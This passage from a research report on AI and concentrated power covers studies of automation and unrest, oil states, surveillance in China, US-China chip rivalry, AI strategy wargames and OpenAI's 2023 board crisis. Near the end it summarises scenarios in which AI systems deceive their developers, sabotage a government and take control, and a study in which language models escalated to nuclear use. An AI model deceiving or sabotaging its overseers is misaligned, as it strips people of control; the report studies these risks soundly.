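| Two great powers | 16% | 3.4% |
| One great power | 59% | 18.2% |

The last row covers 22 years in which the United States fought four wars, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. It was at war in 13 of those years. The war in Afghanistan covered 11 of them, but the other three wars alone covered ten, or 45% of the period. A larger weakness is that the row describes only one country, so readers cannot use it to separate the effects of having no rival from those of American politics or of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

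Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because they are mostly counting different wars. A single dominant power may prevent wars that kill tens of millions while fighting small states more often. If one state dominated AI, Monteiro's argument would apply most strongly to countries without nuclear weapons that the dominant state distrusted. Machines could reduce the dominant state's casualties in such wars. They could also make resistance so hopeless that weak states gave in without fighting, which would be a peaceful but worrying outcome.

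The period after 1991 also provides little evidence about permanent dominance. China's economic growth closed much of the gap on which Wohlforth had relied, and American power did not prevent it. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth still ranked the United States first but described its dominance as partial. A state that controlled transformative AI might be able to stop others from catching up, which the United States could not do.

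### Allison's count of rising powers

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) identifies 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and finds that 12 ended in war. That 75% rate is not the probability of a war between China and the United States. Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan, object to how Allison chose the cases. Historians are more likely to overlook peaceful changes in power than rivalries that led to great wars. If the list missed eight peaceful cases, the rate would be 50%.

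Two of Allison's 16 cases, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe after 1990, came after 1945, and neither led to war. Two cases are too few to prove that nuclear weapons or modern institutions keep the peace, but they give reason to doubt that the older cases are a good guide. In most of the 16 cases, the ruling power expected to lose its position slowly. A sudden lead in AI would give both sides much less time to adjust.

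### China and the United States over AI

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, but later loosened some. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A country that believed a few months' lead would decide the future of the world would probably not sell its rival better chips for a share of the revenue. Yet American leaders have often talked as if they believed this. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

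China has responded mainly by trying to replace American technology. Its government has supported domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, even some that the US government allowed them to buy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. China has made more progress in replacing American AI models than American computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are only months behind.

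The export controls resemble Groves's attempt to corner the uranium supply, and they have likewise given China a strong reason to find its own supply. But China has to reproduce some of the most complex manufacturing in the world rather than find a mineral deposit, so the controls may last longer than Groves's did. China has also shown that it can restrict supplies. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals required for many electronic products and weapons, and it suspended the controls after Trump met President Xi Jinping.

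In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. By the American account, they also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not require either to slow down or admit inspectors. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose to go much further, with an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

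China's conduct looks most like balancing, because it is building its own chips and models to reduce the American advantage rather than accommodate the United States and accept a permanent second place. American policy is closer to denial, an attempt to keep a rival from acquiring what it needs. Neither government is publicly known to have sabotaged the other's AI projects, though successful covert sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure. Theft, however, has occurred. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking confidential AI files.

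China's restraint so far is weak evidence of how it would respond to a much larger American lead. A country only months behind can still hope to catch up, so it has less reason to risk a war than one that expects to fall behind permanently.

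## Statistical studies of job loss, state income, surveillance and unrest

There have been only a handful of wars between great powers, but job losses and protests happen in thousands of places. Researchers can therefore compare the places that a shock hit hardest with those it mostly spared. These comparisons help show whether unemployment leads to violence, whether rulers are safer when they don't depend on taxpayers, and whether surveillance reduces protests.

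### Threshing machines and the English riots of 1830

In August 1830 farm workers in Kent began a wave of arson, looting and machine-breaking that grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. People called them the Captain Swing riots, after the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. The rioters' most famous target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from chaff. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive.

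Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify those that had machines. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one. This gap alone doesn't show that machines caused riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machine use and riots.

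To get round this problem, Caprettini and Voth looked only at the differences in machine numbers that soil could explain. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so clay parishes bought fewer machines. Before 1830, these parishes had been about as peaceful as others. By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison.

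The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. An effect of 6.5 riots per machine looks far too large, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably too high because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of these. If the records were equally poor everywhere, each recorded machine would stand for about nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. The soil method also assumes that wheat parishes had no other reason to riot in 1830, which is uncertain after a poor harvest.

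Machines were more strongly linked to riots where workers had fewer alternatives. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where a displaced labourer could look for other work, the link was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. These two results come from simple comparisons that don't use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

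The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth also cite research that links the riots to the political reforms that followed, including the Great Reform Act of 1832. The British elite seems to have used both repression and concessions, as the theory of the revolution constraint predicts.

### Unemployment and insurgent attacks

Governments often spend aid money on jobs because they believe young men with work will not become rebels. General Peter Chiarelli, an American commander in Iraq, made this argument in 2006. If he was right, places with more unemployment should have more attacks. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) tested this prediction in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines by combining labour surveys with military records of attacks on government and allied forces.

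They found the opposite. The table shows the estimated change in attacks associated with a ten-percentage-point rise in unemployment, after controlling for lasting differences between places and for nationwide changes.

| Country | Places compared | Average unemployment | Change in attacks per 1,000 people | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 104 districts | 11.7% | −0.071 per quarter | no |
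| Philippines | 78 provinces | 10.5% | −0.015 per year | yes |
| Afghanistan | 363 districts | 24.1% | −0.005 per month | no |

In Iraq the change amounts to more than a quarter of the average number of attacks, though the estimate is imprecise. The last column applies the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. Berman and colleagues used a more lenient one-sided test and, by pooling the three countries, could confidently reject the idea that attacks rise with unemployment. In an alternative model for event counts, however, the negative link remains clear only in Iraq, so the data are better evidence against a strong positive link than for a negative one.

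Berman and colleagues suggest several reasons why attacks might fall as unemployment rises. Poor people may sell information about insurgents more cheaply, so an army can buy more of it. Checkpoints and walls may stop both attacks and trade. Insurgents may prefer to fight over prosperous areas, which have more to take.

The researchers compared these explanations by examining how often insurgents attacked soldiers without killing civilians. Insurgents who need local support usually try to avoid civilian deaths. In crowded areas of Iraq and the Philippines, higher unemployment was associated with less precise attacks, as if the insurgents were under pressure and had switched to cruder methods, such as sensor-triggered bombs. This fits the explanations based on information and security measures, but can't distinguish between them.

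These results are compatible with the English ones. Caprettini and Voth estimate what happened when a machine took away work, whereas Berman and colleagues compare attacks with unemployment from any cause, including the army's own checkpoints. The kinds of violence also differ. Anyone with a torch could join a riot, so more angry labourers meant more rioters. An insurgent group needs weapons, training and secrecy. If it can equip only 200 fighters and already has 1,000 volunteers, another 1,000 will not increase the number of attacks.

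The state's ability to police also matters. England had almost no rural police in 1830, so riots could spread before troops arrived. In Iraq, soldiers were already on the streets and paying for tips. Unemployment may therefore increase the desire to rebel in both settings but lead to more violence only where the state is slow to respond. A ruler with automated police would be closer to the Iraqi case, and mass unemployment might leave many people willing to inform for little pay.

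### Whose protests lead to democracy

*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) records which social group dominated each major mass movement against a regime between 1900 and 2006, and whether democracy followed. Movements dominated by industrial workers were most often followed by democracy. The evidence for urban middle-class movements was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democracy.

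Dahlum and colleagues attribute the workers' success to organisation as well as motive. Workers could use unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties to coordinate a challenge to a dictator. In the Arab Spring, organised labour was part of the broad coalition that helped Tunisia become a democracy. Egypt's movement drew mainly on middle-class professionals, and the country returned to autocracy. However, Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and has ruled with few restraints since.

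The data can't show that workers caused democracy in every case, because countries with many factories also tend to be richer, more urban and better educated, and any of these might also help bring democracy. But the result fits the argument about labour leverage, and it suggests that automation could remove the group with the best record of bringing democracy.

A summary of later work from the same project, published by the Research Council of Norway, adds that only non-violent protests are associated with a transition to democracy. Violent protests typically come before a move away from democracy, which may be partly because the worst governments provoke the most violence. The summary also reports that regimes sometimes defuse sustained protest with controlled reforms, and that movements do better when they unite different social groups. A movement of workers displaced by AI would therefore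 need allies among people who still had jobs, whose interests might be quite different.

### Robots, votes and attitudes

In rich democracies, workers threatened by machines have mostly expressed their anger by voting. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). People's current jobs are a poor guide to their exposure because robots may already have pushed them into different ones, so the researchers used characteristics such as age, sex and education to predict the job each person would probably have held before robots spread. People whose predicted jobs were more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right.

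In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found a similar pattern in the United States, where support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in areas with more exposure to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if that exposure had not grown in the years before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

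Many people who lose income to machines turn to right-wing populists, who often don't support more redistribution. Financial self-interest alone doesn't easily explain this, since it should lead these voters to parties that promise more redistribution. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reviews earlier studies which find that welfare payments have not prevented this shift among displaced workers. One explanation is status anxiety, the fear of losing one's place in society, which a payment may do little to relieve.

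Another possibility is that people blame the wrong cause. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang reports three survey experiments in which she told American workers about automation's past and future effects on jobs. The information convinced them that automation was a threat, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Because the experiments used random assignment, they give stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of regions, though reading about a threat is much milder than losing a job. If the result holds more widely, warnings about AI may not lead people to demand protection before they lose their leverage.

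Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India to learn what they get from work besides pay. He works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind also supported the survey. He sorted workers by their main motive.

| Main motive for working | Share of workers | What they would do with a guaranteed income and no job |
|---|---|---|
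| Purpose, learning or contribution | about a third | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 79% would turn to leisure or travel |
| Company and community | 23% | 51% would volunteer or care for others |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% | 55% would start a business, seek another job or do other formal work |

Most people said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of their salary. That share was about the same among low, middle and high earners. The answers are about choosing to quit while others keep working, which may feel very different from becoming unnecessary.

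The political results are more worrying for a ruler who hopes to buy consent. People who worked mainly for money were the most negative about AI's political effects to begin with, and the most eager to dismantle existing institutions. But among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, those who valued work for other reasons showed the sharpest increase in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is rigged. These are correlations, so pessimistic people may just expect the worst from both AI and politics.

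The calculation of when revolt is worthwhile included only people's share of income. If work also gives people purpose and standing, a ruler might have to pay them more than their lost wages to keep them content, and some would not accept any offer. Members of the status-driven group would still want somewhere to compete. Some might start companies, but others could become the ambitious, excluded leaders whom Turchin calls counter-elites.

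However, a populist vote differs from a revolt, and it can concentrate power instead of dispersing it. Voters who want to tear down institutions may choose a leader who promises to do so. Courts and parliaments are among the institutions that could stop such a leader from taking personal control of AI.

### States that live on oil

Oil states offer the best available evidence about governments that don't need their people's taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the usual explanation as "no taxation, no representation". A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay for patronage, so people have less reason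 to demand a say in government and less power to insist on it.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons can't separate the effect of oil from that of other differences between oil states and the rest. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so its lack of democracy may have older causes. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with its own past, which removes the influence of any feature that doesn't change. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. They judged that only eight of 53 resource-reliant states might have suffered a political curse.

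Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and accepted this conclusion for the period before the 1970s. But most of those years provide little evidence about the effects of oil, because few countries produced much of it. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments captured those profits only after the nationalisations and new contracts of the 1970s.

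The difference between oil states and others appears after that change. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it, and at five times the rate of countries producing more than $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross also criticise Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 states because it has no comparison group. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic, but other states democratised much faster.

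Later work has not fully settled the dispute. The political scientist Ranjit Lall handled missing data differently and found support for Andersen and Ross. But their result for the years since 1980 weakens under some other reasonable choices of data and method. A sudden change in many oil states around 1980 is also hard to separate from everything else that changed then.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries after their oil output peaked. Ten years later, 33 were more democratic, though many countries without oil had become more democratic too. Relative to the overall trend, the oil producers' democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points after 15 years, and by about 20 points among larger producers. Two of the three researchers had taken part in the earlier dispute, so an independent replication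 would be valuable.

The most credible form of the oil curse is about dictatorships. Oil money may help an autocrat resist democracy without destroying a democracy that already exists. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar, ruling families controlled the state when the oil revenue arrived, and they still do. Norway does not refute this form of the curse, because it was already a democracy when it found oil.

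When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia promised its people more than $100 billion in new spending and sent troops to help Bahrain's monarchy suppress protests. Both responses suggest that the Gulf monarchies feared revolt even though they did not need their citizens' taxes. They could afford both public spending and repression, and a ruler with AI revenue might be able to as well.

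The history of oil suggests two conditions for the intelligence curse that Drago and Laine predict. First, the ruler must receive the money. Oil did little for dictators while foreign companies kept the profits, and AI profits that stayed with private companies might do equally little for a head of state. This condition would be met immediately if the same people controlled the company and the government. Second, the revenue must arrive before the country has secured its people's rights. A country that secured those rights first would resemble Norway, except that Norway still needed human soldiers, judges and officials to uphold them.

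### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments tend to buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make cameras appear to cause protests, even if each camera prevented some. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman addressed this problem in *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China. They combined a news-based database of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts.

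Their method relies on the weather because heavy rain makes people less likely to gather outdoors, and officials can't control it. If fine weather leads to more unrest in a city and its police then buy more facial recognition technology, the unrest is probably the reason for the purchase. Local governments did buy more of this technology, and more high-resolution cameras, in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest.

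The study also used weather to test whether the purchases worked. Weather that normally encourages unrest had less effect in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. As an invented example, suppose fine weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 14 in a city with little facial recognition, but only from 10 to 11 in a city that has bought a lot. The technology may then have prevented three of the four extra protests.

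This evidence is indirect. Weather explains when protests happen in a city, but it doesn't determine which cities buy the technology, and cities that bought it may also have had better-trained police or stricter officials. The researchers adjusted for differences such as local wealth but could not rule out every other explanation. News reports also miss many protests in a country that censors the press, and would miss even more if surveillance came with tighter censorship.

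The study nevertheless gives some support to the assumption that AI lowers a revolt's chance of success. AI probably does this by making individual protesters easier to identify and punish, which would deter people even if they still wanted change. Chinese police still had to make the arrests, so facial recognition made them more effective but did not replace them. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software for both the government and commercial customers, so unrest can help finance the tools that suppress later unrest.

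The data don't show how well surveillance would work against a nationwide uprising. A camera network that can identify everyone in a crowd of 200 may deter all of them. If a million people fill a capital city, each of them knows the police can't arrest everyone, so the cameras may deter them less.

### When most people lose their jobs

In all these studies of job loss, most people still had work. Even in the English countryside, threshing machines took away winter jobs but had no measurable effect on summer unemployment, and farmers still needed labourers for the harvest. Caprettini and Voth point out that more recent technologies have displaced small groups, such as telephone operators, fairly gradually. These technologies also often created new jobs for skilled workers. Transformative AI might instead displace large groups quickly, without creating new jobs for skilled workers.

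Multiplying the effect of a small shock would not give the effect of a large one, because the studies measure differences between places or people. Suppose automation added 30 protests in every region of a country and another five in the regions with the most robots. A study that compared regions would find an effect of five, because the 30 protests added everywhere would cancel out. The loss of most jobs would happen almost everywhere, so these comparisons would miss its main effect.

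Displaced minorities also had help that a displaced majority would lack. English labourers near a manufacturing town could look for work there, which may explain the weaker link between machines and riots in those parishes. If AI took the town's jobs as well, moving would not help. Past governments could tax the employed majority to support the unemployed, but a future government would have to tax the owners of AI, and the government itself might be the owner.

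A majority could also win elections, and human soldiers whose own families were out of work might refuse to put down its protests. The soldiers who put down the riots of 1830 had not lost their livelihoods.

In the well-known study *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, leaving about three-quarters of its families without a single earner. They found more resignation than revolt. People had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books, and many dropped out of political organisations. This suggests that mass unemployment could weaken people's ability to organise even before a ruler tried to suppress it. But the villagers lived on meagre relief, in a country where most people still worked and the government still depended on them, so their resignation may be a poor guide to a country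 where nearly everyone lost their jobs at once.

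## Strategy games and simulated crises

Strategy exercises simulate situations that nobody can study directly, such as a country where AI has taken most jobs or a world in which one state is about to control transformative AI. The organisers describe a starting situation and give each player or team a role, such as the Chinese government or an AI company. The players decide what to do, a facilitator works out the consequences, sometimes with dice, and the next round starts from there.

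In mathematical games such as Root's, the payoffs determine the answer. In an exercise, people can do things the organisers never expected, which can reveal a possible sequence of events that nobody had considered or expose a mistaken assumption. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One such case is enough to show that a signal can fail, so the promises of restraint that Patell and Guest discuss may fail too.

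Exercises cannot establish the probability of real events. Suppose players attacked a rival's AI project in 20 of 43 games. The 95% confidence interval for the attack rate would be about 32% to 61%, and another thousand games would narrow it. But the interval would describe only how often people attack in this game, with these rules and facilitators. Nobody knows how that rate relates to the chance that a real government would attack.

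The choice of roles also limits what can happen. If three players run a company together and nobody plays its board, the board cannot dismiss the chief executive.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build "radically transformative AI", which its designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, so its findings are preliminary. Around 2020, the designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, but real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their expectations.

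Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policies and decides which AI research to fund, openly or in secret, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams have scores for soft power, military power, cyber power and budget, and their research moves them up through four levels of AI. A team that deploys the most advanced level rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

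Most games had 8 to 12 players and lasted four to five hours. At least 39 of the 43 included some experts on AI or its governance. About half took place in Britain, and five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on dangers from AI.

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, on the final turn. In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. The attackers were usually a government and a company from the same country, and they might use a cyber operation to halt the leader's research or steal it. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Occasionally one side gained a decisive strategic advantage through cyber power before anyone had built the most advanced AI.

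Having several winners was not necessarily safer than having one, because each team rolled separately for safety and a single unsafe system was enough to ruin the ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that three systems would all be safe was only 51%.

Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare. When teams signed one, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Facilitators almost always offered teams the chance to delay deploying the most advanced AI, but no team ever delayed over imminent safety concerns.

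In the games, Chinese companies usually acted as part of their government, whereas American companies often worked behind their government's back. The American government found it hard to nationalise a company and tended to form a partnership late in the game. The companies often kept the final decision about deployment while the state provided armed protection, so it is unclear who would win if the two fell out. Players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to dominate the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that their scepticism may be realistic, or that players may find such an extreme outcome hard to imagine despite precedents such as the East India Company.

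All these findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Each facilitator listed recurring events separately before they grouped their answers, but they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement should not be counted as three independent observations. They did not count how the games ended, so "often" and "quite a few" cannot be converted into rates.

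The rules may have produced some of the patterns. Teams could build on research that others had published, and facilitators sometimes introduced a breakthrough as an independent discovery, which made several teams more likely to finish together. Players who expect a game to end soon also have little to lose from a war that would ruin a real country. Most players came from Europe or the United States and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, so the facilitators' observation that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States may reflect how Western players imagine China.

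### RAND's exercises

In April 2026, RAND published its account of Breakwater, the game about attacks on a rival's AI programme. The researchers want to know when competitors would use cyber attacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They present findings from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses, which is appropriate for such a game. If players attacked when they believed AGI was one year away, for example, the organisers could repeat the crisis with AGI ten years away and see whether the attacks stopped.

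An earlier game, Tsunami, covers a longer process. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes players acting as national leaders who must bring AGI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems.

In another series, called Day After AGI, RAND asks players to act as senior American security officials and advise the president on how to respond to a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers six exercises that used the Two Moonshots scenario. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. This is an easy test of the state's power over a company, because the company came forward and wanted help. Since every player acts as an American official, the exercises cannot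 reveal a misunderstanding between two governments like the one Swaine describes.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also includes the Societal Warfare games, in which unemployment is central. In seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI safety and job losses, followed by physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, cyber intrusion and sabotage in time to respond. They concluded that the propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because it was convincing.

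The organisers wrote the unrest into the scenario, so these games are not evidence that job losses cause unrest. But they suggest that unrest at home could worsen a crisis abroad. A government might mistake its unemployed citizens for foreign agents, or blame a foreign state for an attack by its own citizens.

### Presidents, companies and boards

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has developed exercises about very rapid AI progress. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one such exercise with a dozen players, whose roles included the US president, the president's chief of staff, the AI safety community and a rogue AI. Because different people play the president and the chief of staff, the exercise can include a dispute inside the government. Simulating a similar dispute inside a company would require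 separate players for its chief executive and its board.

One participant played two versions of the project's exercise. In one, a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one, but it had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. The games illustrate how much can depend on which government the organisers make cautious, though two games can't establish how likely either outcome is.

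About 25 exercises also informed *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a written scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company keeps using an AI that is deceiving it, and humans lose control. In the "slowdown" ending, the company discovers the deception and goes back to systems it can monitor. The president helps it acquire much of its American competitors' computing power, and a small committee of officials and executives oversees the project. The United States later reaches an agreement with China. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress protests, and the regime falls in a bloodless coup.

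The slowdown ending is a written scenario rather than the result of an exercise, and its writers recommend neither ending. It illustrates Forethought's warning about secret loyalties, since the Chinese government loses power to machines it thought it controlled. The American committee holds together without a violent struggle, an outcome the writers were free to choose. Players with conflicting goals might have tried to expel one another, and members of a real committee could do the same.

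*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another of the project's scenarios, features several competing companies. Under pressure to release new models, some executives argue in the boardroom that their engineers need more time to fix problems. That dispute is about when to deploy AI, but it could also become one about who commands it, because a chief executive might use the fear of falling behind to overrule a cautious board.

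### Crises played by language models

Language models can play many more games than human experts have time for. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

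In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
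| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

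GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all four games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a ruler who tested an AI commander only in calm conditions might badly misjudge how it would act under time pressure, which a rival's approaching breakthrough could create.

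These escalation rates are evidence about the models, but only weak evidence about states. In one crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. When Claude played against Gemini in the same scenario, they escalated to threats of strategic attack within 16 turns. The states and their circumstances were the same in both games, so much of the difference came from the choice of models.

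Real leaders have been more restrained, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people, but warns that the world may not have faced enough severe crises to test human restraint. An earlier study that Payne cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in this tournament also decided alone, whereas human leaders have advisers who can object and officers who can refuse orders.

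Payne also finds that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. The theory of preventive war predicts this, but the result only weakly supports it. The scenario text for the rising power included the phrase "this opportunity may not come again", and the models' training data had probably included many texts about such rivalries, so the models may have been repeating a familiar argument.

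In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Possible causes include the training data, the wording of the instructions and the rules of the game. A developer would need to know which cause mattered before trying to make a model more cautious.

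How models behave would matter more to states if rulers relied on them for advice or let them command forces. But Payne's rates may not apply to current models. OpenAI, for example, has since moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

### How the games ended

Intelligence Rising and Payne's tournament allow a rough comparison of outcomes, although only Payne provides counts. The rows overlap because a game could include an attack and still end with one or several leaders.

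| Outcome | Intelligence Rising: 43 games, human players | Payne's tournament: 21 games, language models |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant actor | sometimes; no count | one winner in all 21 |
| Several leading actors | often; no count | none |
| Attack or war | second-placed side attacked in "quite a few" games | nuclear weapons used in 20, all-out nuclear war in 2 |

The 21 winners are not evidence that one state would come to dominate the world. Each beat a single opponent in a territorial dispute, and if neither side had won outright by the last turn, the final balance between them determined the winner. Intelligence Rising allowed several winners, but play ended soon after they appeared, so it cannot show whether they would have shared power or fought.

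Neither game tests whether a victory would lead to stable rule. No winner had to keep an inner circle loyal for 20 years, choose an heir or persuade the public to accept mass unemployment. An exercise about those problems would have to begin after one side had won and continue until the ruler died or lost power. It would need separate players for the ruler, ministers, generals and engineers.

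## Case reports of fights over AI companies, 2023 to 2026

People in the disputes over AI companies since 2023 have risked jobs, contracts and billions of dollars, while players in a strategy exercise risk nothing comparable. Four questions apply to each dispute: who had formal authority, who could withhold something the others needed, how the dispute ended, and whether the outcome lasted.

### Five days at OpenAI

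In November 2023 the board of a charity controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on that board. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone else.

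| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Sutskever and the three outside directors dismiss Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with the board, and remove Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigns. Microsoft learns of the decision minutes before the public. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and senior staff press the board to bring Altman back. |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. |
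| Monday 20 November | Employees publish a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstates Altman and resigns. About 500 sign at first, and the total soon passes 700 of roughly 770 employees. Sutskever signs too. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Altman and the board agree in principle that he will return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director to stay. |

The directors kept their legal authority until they agreed to give it up, but they lost because they could not make 700 employees stay. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the employees could have resumed much of their work there.

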